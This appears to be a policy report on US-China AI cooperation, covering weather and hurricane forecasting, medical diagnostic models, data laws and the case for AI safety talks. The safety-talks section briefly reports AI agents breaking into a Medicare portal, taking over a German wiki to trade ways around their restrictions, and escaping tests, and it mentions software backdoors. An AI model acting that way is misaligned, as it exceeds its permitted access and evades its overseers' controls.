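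In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles and found them better than the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every range. The AI ensembles' advantage on wind shrank as the winds went further beyond the old records. The researchers also found that, in older comparisons of single forecasts, changing only the data used as the truth could reverse the ranking of the models.

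The choice of score also matters. Scoring only the days when a record fell favours a forecaster who always predicts records, because false alarms don't count. Zhang and colleagues knew this, so they also compared the models on days when the forecast itself exceeded the record, and got the same result. However, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, an October 2026 paper by Biegert, the same Zhang and colleagues, found that the ranking depends heavily on the score. The physics model tended to score better when only real extremes counted, while AI models generally scored better when false alarms were also penalised. The AI models' errors were mostly missed extremes, and the physics model's were mostly false alarms.

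The April warning therefore still applies to AI models that give a single forecast. The newer ensembles seem to forecast heat better than physics-based models do, but the evidence comes from one year. It is not yet clear whether they also forecast extreme winds better.

### Hurricanes

Hurricanes are a harder test because forecasters have to use the models before they know the outcome. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI weather models in live operations in 2025. Its *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the centre's official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead, and beat its eastern Pacific track forecasts from two to five days ahead. Official forecasters were still better than every model at predicting which storms would strengthen rapidly.

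heise online's early report *AI beats meteorologists* said that DeepMind's AI model had surpassed human experts, with a five-day track error of 165 nautical miles against about 360 for the main American physics model. The lead over the physics model was large, but the final figures show only a narrow lead over human forecasters in the Atlantic. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that DeepMind's model was again the most accurate for tracks in early September 2026.

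*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) found that Google's model gave better location forecasts than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. A mayor could use such a model to decide which stretch of coast to evacuate, but it would be a poor guide to whether the shelters' roofs will hold.

### What a safe forecast is

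Under the working definition of AI safety, an agent that opens a forbidden folder has failed. A weather forecast is harder to judge. If a model gives a 30% chance of record heat and no record is set, the model hasn't failed, because 70% of such days should pass without a record. Testing the model requires collecting many days with a 30% forecast and checking whether record heat occurred on about 30% of them. Meteorologists call a model that passes this check calibrated, and calibration is a large part of what its designers want.

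A weather model turns one set of numbers into another, and it has no passwords or internet access to misuse. Fenghe, from the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), is different because it uses a language model to provide weather services, and a language model can report a typhoon that does not exist. The CMA began opening Fenghe to outside developers in July 2026, according to its *Fenghe goes open-source as Global Initiative kicks off* (2026).

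Simple malfunctions happen too. The first operational version of ECMWF's AIFS had a fault in its rain forecasts, which ECMWF corrected six months later, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). That fault clearly violates the definition, but the models' underprediction of record heat is a less obvious case. The models met their developers' specification by minimizing average error, but they did not give cities the warnings of dangerous heat they wanted.

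### Weather data and satellite images

American and Chinese weather services already exchange data every day through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. Stations take readings at fixed hours, and many launch balloons twice a day. Each national service shares its readings through the WMO's network, and forecasting centres around the world use them to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. A policy that members adopted in 2021 requires them to share core data free of charge and without restrictions. In September 2026 the WMO's website still listed the United States as a member, next to an announcement by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The site also regularly carries news from the China Meteorological Administration (CMA).

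Both countries have a selfish reason to share weather observations. Weather in the middle latitudes mostly moves from west to east, so a storm that passes over China may affect the weather in California several days later. China needs American observations too, since no country can forecast more than a few days ahead from its own measurements alone.

The exchange also has weak points. In 2025 the US National Weather Service cut balloon launches at several stations because of staff shortages, which reduced the data available to everyone, including China. China treats some weather data as secret, and in October 2023 its Ministry of State Security announced that it had found hundreds of illegal stations sending weather readings abroad, some of them near military sites. Weather data has military uses because wind and cloud affect aircraft, missiles and landings. Readings from ordinary stations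 add little to what satellites already show, but detailed readings taken beside an air base might be useful.

After a disaster, the two countries can also share satellite images through the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters, which has operated since 2000. An authorised agency in the affected country calls a duty officer, who works out which satellites can photograph the area. The space agencies supply the images free, and specialists turn them into maps for the rescuers. NOAA and the US Geological Survey joined in the Charter's early years, and the China National Space Administration joined in 2007. All three were still members in 2025. China received images through the Charter after the Sichuan earthquake in 2008.

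AI could speed up the mapping of collapsed houses after an earthquake, which matters when people are under rubble. Researchers from both countries could test their programs on images of past earthquakes and count how many collapsed houses each program missed. Because the same programs could help an air force check whether its bombs hit, the researchers could share the test results without sharing the programs.

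### Legal and political obstacles

The two governments signed their first Science and Technology Agreement in 1979, and the American and Chinese weather services added their own protocol on atmospheric science the same year. In December 2024 the governments renewed the agreement for five years but narrowed it to basic research between government agencies. American officials said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. Scientists can therefore study monsoons together, but a project to build an AI model of the monsoon would probably fall outside the agreement. Lawyers would have to decide whether the agreement covers comparing forecasts that each side has already made.

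NASA faces a stricter rule. Since 2011, Congress has barred it from using its funds for bilateral cooperation with China unless it first certifies that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. In September 2025, NASA also restricted Chinese citizens' access to its buildings and networks. Congress's rule doesn't cover work in larger international groups, and NASA is not the American member of the Charter, so sharing images after disasters can continue. But the rule makes it difficult for NASA, which has many of the best American climate instruments, to work directly with Chinese scientists.

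The United States also left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. In the same month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the UN's climate convention and its panel of climate scientists. These withdrawals make it difficult to carry out Sun's plan to work through UN frameworks if the project is about climate policy. But the WMO was not on the list, and the administration may still want better hurricane forecasts, so American and Chinese scientists would do well to present such a project as weather forecasting.

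### Which projects pass

The following table applies the four tests to the main proposals. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Project | Do both gain? | Does each bring something? | Is the military value low? | Would it survive a quarrel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging weather observations | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Comparing AI forecasts of extremes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
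| Sharing satellite images after disasters | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably |
| Building a weather model together | A little | Partly | Partly | Doubtful |
| Climate finance and green technology | Yes | Yes | Depends on the product | Doubtful |

Exchanging observations is the clearest candidate for cooperation, but the United States and China already do it, and it needs steady funding more than new diplomacy. The same is true of sharing satellite images, although a shared test of damage-mapping software would also be useful.

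The United States and China have little reason to build a weather model together. Each already has several and can download good ones from elsewhere. Each would also have to check the shared software for hidden backdoors, one of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues identified. Cooperation on climate finance and green technology may well be worthwhile, but it belongs in the trade talks because it involves tariffs and security fears much more than AI.

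The best new project would be a yearly comparison of AI forecasts of tropical storms. American forecasters know the Atlantic and eastern Pacific best, and Chinese forecasters know the typhoons that strike their coast. Before the season, the two weather services would agree on the scores and on which data to treat as the truth, since the October papers show how much both can change the result. They would need separate scores for track, peak wind, missed storms and false alarms. *Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, 2026) uses a similar system, ECMWF's scorecards for extremes, to compare AI and physics models.

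During the season, each service would run its AI model on storms in all three regions and store the forecasts, recording when each was made. The services would exchange forecasts only after the season ended, when they would no longer be useful to a navy. Neither side would see the other's model. The Chinese would learn whether Fengqing underestimates peak winds as Google's model does, and the Americans would learn how their model performs on typhoons that might hit Guam. If the governments quarrelled in the spring, the stored forecasts would still be available to exchange in the autumn.

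## Health care

In the 1990s, American and Chinese researchers compared the pregnancies of almost 250,000 Chinese women to test whether a cheap vitamin pill prevents neural tube defects, in which the brain or spine fails to close during the first weeks of pregnancy. Many affected babies die or are disabled for life. The project used no AI, but it is a good example of what the two countries can learn from each other's patients.

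### The folic acid study

The partners were the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Beijing Medical University, according to CDC's *Folic acid use in China reduces neural tube birth defects* (1999). Doctors already knew that folic acid helped women who had previously had a pregnancy affected by a neural tube defect. *Trends of neural tube defects in urban China* describes a randomised trial in which 0.6% of such women had a second affected pregnancy if they received folic acid, against 3.6% if they did not. It was less clear whether a small daily dose of folic acid alone would protect women in general.

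Between 1993 and 1995, a public health campaign asked women in two parts of China to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day from their premarital medical examination through the third month of pregnancy. Neural tube defects were common in the northern area and rare in the southern one. 130,142 women took the pills at some point, and 117,689 took none.

*Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China* (1999) compares women who took folic acid pills around conception with women who registered before pregnancy and took none. In the north, the rate of defects was 1.0 per 1,000 pregnancies with folic acid and 4.8 without. Among northern women who took more than 80% of their pills, the risk was 85% lower. In the south, the rate was 0.6 with folic acid and 1.0 without, a reduction of 41%, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 to 64%.

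The study was not randomised, so the women who took the pills may also have eaten better or seen doctors more often. The northern rate without folic acid is also based on only 16 cases among 3,318 pregnancies. But the result agrees with the earlier randomised trial, and better diets alone would hardly explain a fall of almost 80%.

Both countries gained from the work. At one case per 1,000 pregnancies, a study of 10,000 women would find about ten cases, so the researchers needed a very large population, which China could provide. The National Center on Birth Defects and Developmental Disabilities (2005) pointed out that the result from southern China mattered to Americans because the usual rate there was similar to their own. The US government had recommended the same dose of folic acid since 1992, so the study confirmed existing American policy. Researchers later used the Chinese records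 to check whether folic acid causes miscarriages, and HealthDay reported that it does not. They had been unable to settle the question earlier because they lacked a large group of women whose vitamin intake they knew.

The benefit of folic acid reached Chinese women slowly. In the early 2000s, the rate of neural tube defects in parts of the rural north was still about 10 per 1,000 births. China did not add folic acid for rural women to a national package of health services until 2009, according to *Socioeconomic inequality in periconceptional folic acid supplementation in China*.

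The project also continued through some bad years in US-China relations. The researchers were still recording births during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, and they published their results in November 1999, six months after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

### Why a diagnostic model can fail abroad

A model that looks for cancer in X-rays learns from thousands of images that doctors have labelled. It may learn what a tumour looks like, but also the contrast of one hospital's scanner or the typical age of its patients, and those clues can cause errors at another hospital. The model then no longer works as its developers intended, which doctors can show by comparing its results with biopsies. American and Chinese doctors also agree on what a cancer detector is for, which makes it an easier subject for dialogue than a chatbot.

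Patients also differ between the two countries. Ground-glass nodules are faint spots on lung scans that sometimes turn out to be cancer. Of 22 studies of AI for judging them, 18 came from China and none tested its model on a non-Asian population, according to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*. The typical patient in those studies is an East Asian woman who has never smoked, while patients in Western screening programmes are more often older smokers. The Chinese developers can't use domestic patients alone to test whether their models work on American smokers.

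Models that hospitals already use also have trouble with unfamiliar patients. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of such models. In the country or city where they were developed, the models were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the clinicians' 76.3%. The two sets of studies cover different diseases and models, so the difference between 82.9% and 74.1% doesn't measure how much accuracy any single model loses when it is used elsewhere.

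### One breast cancer model in three countries

Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained several models on American breast X-rays and tested them on images from China, India and Britain. The table gives the results for the model that did best on the American images. The score is the AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen image with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

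| Test images | Number | AUC | Change from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 714 | 0.867 | |
| China | 1,032 | 0.568 | −0.299 |
| Britain | 322 | 0.630 | −0.236 |

On the Chinese images, the model did little better than chance. When set to give false alarms for 5% of women without cancer, it found about 47% of the cancers in the American images but only 11 to 14% in the three foreign collections. The model that performed best on the Chinese images scored only 0.612.

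Differences between American and Chinese women explain only part of this drop, perhaps a small part. The American images were scans of old X-ray films, while the Chinese ones came from digital machines. Image type can't be the whole explanation either, because the score also fell on the British images, which were scanned films too. About 70% of the Chinese cases were cancers, compared with 40% of the American ones. The proportion of cancers doesn't affect the AUC by itself, but a different mix of patients may include harder cases. Gabbualoy and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its score on the same 714 American images, which probably inflated the American result a little.

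Other models remain more accurate on data from new sources. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two models trained in the same way, each on 904,170 photographs of the back of the eye, one set from London and the other from Shanghai. Both did well on images very different from their training images, although their accuracy varied with the patients' age. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a commercial system for finding prostate cancer whose AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.91 on outside patients.

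Models that predict survival give equally mixed results. In *Machine Learning-Based Survival Prediction in Early-Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, an American model ranked 505 Chinese patients about as reliably as American ones. In *Interpretable machine-learning risk stratification at the time of diagnosis*, a prostate cancer model had an AUC of only 0.59 in a much smaller Chinese group. Nobody can tell in advance which models will work in another country, so hospitals have to test each one on their own patients.

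### Sending the model to the hospital

Sending a model to a foreign hospital is the simplest way to test it on patients there without moving their records. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, tested ten models on 466,135 chest X-rays, of which 161,175 came from Jinling Hospital in Nanjing. The team included researchers from Stanford University and hospitals in China, Japan and Germany. The Jinling images never left the hospital. Staff there ran the models and sent out only the anonymous scores and the correct labels for each image.

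The researchers set the models to catch 95% of the X-rays that showed a given problem. At that setting, the best two models correctly cleared only 37% of the X-rays without it. Three leading models scored 9 to 15 percentage points lower on hospital collections they had never seen than on well-known public ones. The unseen collections also came from Germany and Japan, so this is not a gap between China and the West. Some of the models had trained on data from the public collections, so their higher scores there may partly reflect familiarity.

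The hospitals' labels were also hard to compare. Fewer than 1% of Jinling's X-rays carried the label for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, against 38% in Nagoya. The patients were different, but radiologists may also differ in what they think worth recording. Xu and colleagues had to translate 41 Chinese labels into 36 English ones, and dropped three that had no good match. A model could therefore seem to fail in Nanjing because of how a label was translated. Before a joint test, American and Chinese radiologists could label the same few hundred images and see how often they disagree.

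They would also have to compare the right numbers. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, using a hypothetical model that correctly identifies 95% of sick patients and 37% of healthy ones.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 300 |
| Sick patients flagged | 95 | 285 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 567 | 441 |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 14% | 39% |

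The model works equally well in both hospitals, but doctors in hospital A will see many more false alarms and may conclude that it is broken.

A hospital that receives a model from abroad could copy it, so developers may want to start with models that anyone can already download. The program could also contain hidden code that sends out patient records, so the hospital should run it on a computer without an internet connection. The results can also reveal information about patients, especially when a disease is rare. One American collection in the study had only three X-rays with a lung lesion, and someone who knew one of those patients might learn private information about them from the results.

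The hospital can reduce this last risk by sending totals instead of a line for each patient. For one disease at one setting, four totals are enough: sick patients flagged, sick patients missed, healthy patients flagged, and healthy patients cleared. The hospital could also leave out any total below ten.

### Training a model together

Hospitals can also train a shared model without pooling their records, a method called federated learning. Each hospital starts with the same model, trains it for a while on its own patients and sends back the changed parameters. A coordinator averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients. For two hospitals with n₁ and n₂ patients, whose training gives parameters w₁ and w₂, the new model is

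w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The hospitals then start again from w and repeat the process, often hundreds of times.

The model parameters that hospitals share contain information about their patients. In experiments, researchers have used shared parameters to rebuild recognisable training images and to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A common defence, secure aggregation, uses encryption so that the coordinator sees only the combined result. This doesn't help if only one American and one Chinese hospital take part, because each can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's. With ten hospitals from each country, the American hospitals together could at most recover the combined Chinese contribution, which reveals much less about any one patient.

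Hospitals can also add random noise to their updates so that no single patient has much influence on them. This protects privacy better but makes the model less accurate. Neither defence stops a partner from sending bad updates on purpose, for example to make the model miss a certain kind of tumour.

Joint training requires much more trust than testing, and its legal position is less clear, so exchanging test results is the better start for two rivals.

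### Health and genetic data laws

Both governments now treat their citizens' medical data as a national security matter. The limits below were in force in 2025, so a new project would have to check for later changes.

A US Justice Department rule took effect in April 2025 to keep large sets of sensitive personal data away from China and several other countries. It applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans and genomic data on more than 100, even if the data is anonymous or encrypted. The rule bans the sale of such data to Chinese buyers and other deals that would give them access to genomic data in bulk. An American hospital may still hire a Chinese company that would see health records, but only under strict security requirements.

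The rule targets commercial deals and exempts research funded by the US government. Separately, since April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has barred institutions in China from its controlled-access databases, which hold detailed genetic and medical records. These include SEER, the cancer registry used to build both of the survival models described above. A Chinese hospital can therefore no longer get SEER records to build a model, though American researchers can still ask it to test one they have built.

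China has separate rules for genetic material and for personal data. Under its regulations on human genetic resources, in force since 2019, foreign organisations need a Chinese partner, and usually government approval, to collect Chinese samples or take them abroad. The National Health Commission has handled these approvals since 2024. Giving foreigners access to gene sequences from more than 500 people can require a security review. The detailed rules of 2023 exclude medical images and ordinary clinical data from the definition of genetic information, so X-rays are much easier to work with than genomes.

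Identifiable X-rays still fall under China's personal data law, which classes health information as sensitive. A hospital must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before sending such information on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year. For fewer people, it can usually use a standard contract or obtain a certificate. The law does not cover properly anonymised data, though the American rule does. A folic acid project that sent identifiable records on 247,831 women to Atlanta would now need the assessment.

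These laws favour sending the model to the hospital and returning only totals, because neither country treats four numbers describing 20,000 patients as 20,000 health records. The legal status of scores for each patient is less clear. Jinling could send them because they were anonymous, but an American hospital that sold the same kind of file to a Chinese company might break the US rule. It is also unclear how either country would treat the parameters that hospitals exchange in federated learning, which contain no readable patient names but might allow an expert to recover part of an image.

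### Outbreaks and new drugs

The experts who met in Beijing in October 2025 recommended joint AI research on both health care and biotechnology, which pose very different security risks. A program that finds broken ribs is almost useless to someone planning an attack, but some knowledge about viruses and toxic chemicals would help them.

Detecting an outbreak need not involve such knowledge. An AI system can search hospital reports for an unusual rise in pneumonia. Each country would benefit from learning a week earlier of a new disease in the other. They could test their systems on past flu seasons and compare how soon each raised the alarm and how often it was wrong. This could be done with weekly case counts, without exchanging biological samples.

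Getting an early warning in a real outbreak would be harder, since an agreement to compare software would not oblige either country to report anything. A government may hesitate to report a disease that could close its borders to trade and travel, and the two countries still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026 and so lost an obvious place to exchange such warnings.

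The security risk increases when researchers move from counting patients to predicting how a virus might change, because the same prediction could help one laboratory prepare a vaccine and another make a disease worse. Similarly, a drug discovery program that predicts which molecules are poisonous lets a chemist discard them, but someone else could use it to look for poisons. Repurposing such a program may take little effort, so a partner's initial good intentions offer little protection.

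Governments should keep detailed models of dangerous pathogens and toxins out of a general health project. Officials could still discuss safeguards, such as who may use these models and which results researchers should not publish. Ordinary drug development needs less help from diplomats, because companies already license drugs between the two countries and have strong commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret.

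### How the uses compare

The four tests of mutual benefit give quite different results for these projects. The ratings are again judgements.

| Project | Do both gain? | Does each bring something? | Is the military value low? | Would it survive a quarrel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing diagnostic models in each other's hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Large studies of prevention, like the folic acid one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
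| Training a diagnostic model together | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful |
| Comparing outbreak detection on past data | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably |
| Sharing models of dangerous pathogens | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Discovering drugs together | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method | Doubtful |

The folic acid project continued through several quarrels, but a similar study would take years and would now have to satisfy much stricter data laws. Testing an existing model may take only weeks once the hospitals have agreed on the labels. If relations break down after that, each hospital still has its own records and results. Universities and hospitals can also arrange such a test themselves, without relying on the narrowed Science and Technology Agreement.

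Even a harmless project can draw political objections, however. A member of Congress could easily object to Stanford working with Jinling Hospital, which belongs to the Chinese military, even though the work concerned chest X-rays and the images stayed in Nanjing. American hospitals could lower that risk by choosing civilian partners and publishing the test plan before they start.

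## Would such talks make either country safer?

A shared test of X-ray software helps patients whom doctors can count. Talks about AI safety are harder to justify, because if they work, certain accidents don't happen, and nobody can count those. The case for the talks rests on four premises:

1. An AI system that acts outside its design in one country can harm the other.
2. Each country would learn something about safety that it would not learn alone.
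3. What it learned would change what its companies and agencies do.
4. The gain would exceed what the rival gains and what the talks cost.

A government needs the first premise to have a reason to want its rival's systems to improve, but not to want better systems of its own.

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Semafor collected the views of three US senators, who did not divide along party lines. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them, partly because he thought AI would threaten China's culture as much as America's. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. His objection concerns the fourth premise. None of the three discussed the harder questions of whether either country would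 learn anything from the talks or act on it.

### Accidents that cross borders

American AI agents have already got into foreign computers. OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal, and in spring 2026 they took over a disused German software wiki. Imran Khalid's commentary *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) says they posted there about 18,000 times, exchanging ways around their restrictions. The agents could just as easily have taken over a Chinese site.

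Chinese officials seem to take the danger of AI seriously. In September 2026, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed this matched private thinking in Xi's government. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the newspaper that China was watching incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in very closely.

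However, no AI accident in either country is known to have done serious harm in the other. Khalid points out that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in the German incident or the Hugging Face break-in. Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models because people use them in cyberattacks, which is misuse rather than an accident. There is also little evidence of the military risk. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects fatal mistakes to happen repeatedly, but he told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

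Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, makes a different objection. He accepts that the Party would hate an uncontrollable AI, but calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want to negotiate about it, since China could keep its own companies under control instead.

That would not protect China from other countries' agents, though. An American agent could still get into a Chinese port's computers. The lack of known Chinese accidents is also weak evidence, since Chinese companies publish much less about such risks. Seth Center, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, estimates that these companies are only a few months behind their American competitors, so they may soon have similar accidents. The first premise is therefore well supported for small intrusions, but a cross-border disaster is still a forecast.

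### What the talks could teach

The two countries have different experience to offer. American developers have had to work out why their agents escaped from tests, while Chinese regulators have spent years examining models before release. Center also thinks Chinese researchers now take the risks more seriously than in 2024, so the Americans would have more people to talk to. He added in a WVIA interview, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), that having several capable models of its own has given China confidence.

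Xiao offers the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what each side can gain from the other, saying that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. But this is also evidence against the second premise, because anyone can download such a model without diplomatic talks. Chinese engineers can also read the long reports that OpenAI and outside investigators have published on the incident. A sceptic could reasonably say that the useful knowledge is either already public or too secret to share. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Semafor mentions.

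Some American supporters of the talks give Chinese officials another reason to say little. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She wants to keep talking because it shows Americans where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed. She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to stick to a prepared statement. Knowing a rival's weaknesses is also a matter of intelligence and doesn't make anyone's AI more reliable.

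The reply to the sceptic is that some knowledge, such as scoring rules, is neither public nor dangerous. An institute might also explain why it gave up on a safeguard that looked promising. Outsiders seldom hear about such failures because institutes have little reason to publish them. This makes the second premise plausible, but only for modest lessons, since either side is unlikely to reveal how its best model works.

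### Whether anyone would act on it

Supporters can point to the 2024 statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a breaking of the seal" because it proved the two countries could do something on AI. But the United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, and neither country is known to have changed its weapons or procedures because of the statement.

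Both governments have changed their views since then. Sullivan says the Chinese used to regard loss of control as "a bit abstract". Xiao notes that by July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference to AI safety. The Trump administration set up its voluntary testing process after Mythos appeared. Alarming events seem to have caused these changes, and official talks had little to do with them. Still, a government that is already worried is more likely to use a good method when it hears of one.

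Competition between the two countries works against such talks. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) said in May that the prevailing logic in Washington was that of a "winner-takes-all race". In September Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said, "You cannot do safety from second place." Center suspects that Beijing may be happy to let Americans argue about slowing down while Chinese companies sell their models around the world. Scott Kennedy, also of CSIS, thinks a lack of guardrails probably suits both presidents "just fine".

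These are strong reasons to doubt that either country will slow down for the other's sake, but much weaker reasons to doubt that either will make small improvements. A developer that starts counting an agent's blocked escape attempts as failures loses almost no time in the race. Heck's remark is even an argument for talking. If the country in second place really can't do safety, its systems will endanger the leader, which then has good reason to share precautions that take little effort.

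Someone would still have to tell the engineers what was learned at the meeting. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge while governments have the power. China's Cyberspace Administration could require developers to run a new test, while CAISI could only try to persuade American ones. No developer in either country is known to have changed a safeguard because of official talks between the two. The third premise is the weakest of the four, at least until the specialists have met a few times.

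### What the rival gains and what the talks cost

The fourth premise is too strict if taken literally. American AI agents have caused most of the known break-ins, so better control over them might protect China more than it protects the United States, but the United States would lose nothing by that. Only knowledge that the rival could use to do harm or get ahead should count against the talks.

A rough calculation shows how the premises fit together. Let H be the harm that a better safeguard would prevent, a the chance that the talks teach a country something useful, and b the chance that somebody then acts on it. Let L be the damage the rival could do with what it learns, and C the cost of holding the talks. Then

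net benefit = a × b × H − L − C

Suppose H is $10 billion, a is 25% and b is 20%. The expected gain is then $500 million. If the meetings and staff cost $20 million, the talks are worth holding unless L is more than $480 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the serious objections are about leaks and rarely about the price of the meetings.

Blumenthal's fear of theft is the most obvious of these. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, that is, of training their own models to reproduce what the American ones do. But distillation requires access to a model's answers, which a meeting about test scores wouldn't provide. The talks would add to the danger only if American delegates gave away their elicitation methods.

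Past agreements with China raise another objection. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now believes that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cyber agreement put American companies at a disadvantage. The newspaper suggests that Beijing won concessions in both cases by presenting itself as behind. Remler wants the administration to go into AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations". His advice is sensible, but those agreements were bargains, and China would have no concessions to win if the two sides only compared findings.

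Chinese officials have their own version of this worry, the "trap" that Sullivan described. Their worry is understandable, because a limit agreed today would preserve the American lead. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China seems to be racing to reach parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

Although an exchange of findings sets no limits, one side could use the other's admissions against it. In summer 2026, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Washington considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. If a Chinese engineer admitted to a flaw, the United States might cite it in a new rule. China has done something similar. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The two sides could reduce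 this risk by starting with open-weight models, whose flaws anyone can already look for.

The fourth premise probably holds for both countries in an exchange that narrow. It becomes doubtful once they discuss what their most powerful closed models can do.

### Dialogues broken off in political crises

Even useful talks help only while they continue. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended dialogues on law enforcement, climate change and military matters. The climate talks resumed after about three months and cooperation against drugs after about 17. The maritime military talks resumed after about 20 months, in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. According to Kimmel, the embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001 also led to major pullbacks.

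Cancelling a meeting lets a government show anger without losing trade or lives, and it hurts most when the other side wanted the meeting more. The Americans wanted the AI talks more than the Chinese did in 2024, so the talks would have been a good target for China to cancel in a crisis.

The Geneva dialogue lapsed without a crisis when the US administration changed. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue it, but they didn't seem particularly interested. The present dialogue also depends heavily on the two leaders, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. In Shenzhen, he told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", The Straits Times reported.

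Unofficial talks appear to last longer, although there is little evidence. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University spans seven years, including the suspensions of 2022, but it is unclear whether the group met in the months after Pelosi's visit. Still, governments gain little by cancelling a meeting of professors. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. The best known, IDAIS, began only in October 2023, and there has been no comparable break since.

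Xiao says direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become increasingly limited. She says researchers need to know that joining a discussion won't make it harder for them to travel later, and she suggests meeting online or in third countries.

Suspending talks harms some kinds of cooperation more than others. Two institutes that have already exchanged scoring rules can keep using them during a suspension, but an incident channel is useless unless someone still answers. The two governments would therefore do well to exchange methods early, while relations are good, and to agree in writing that the channel stays open if other talks are suspended. China might ignore such a clause, but it would then at least be breaking a specific promise.

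### The chip rule and the speeches in Shenzhen

In May, the Commerce Department's export control bureau reminded American companies that they already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to firms with Chinese headquarters, even outside China (BIS, 2026). Chinese developers could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. The interim rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to stop this.

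Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that sells significant computing capacity to companies based in China. Existing centres have 90 days after the rule takes effect to obtain approval, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. New licence requirements also apply to advanced chips for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule exempts some systems that recommend products or posts online, and many shipments to American companies in the five countries.

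The effect could be large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented overseas centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (Business Times, 2026) describes a tacit bargain that had kept the trade truce going, in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything "other than maybe Taiwan". His comparison is worrying for the AI dialogue because Taiwan caused the 2022 suspensions.

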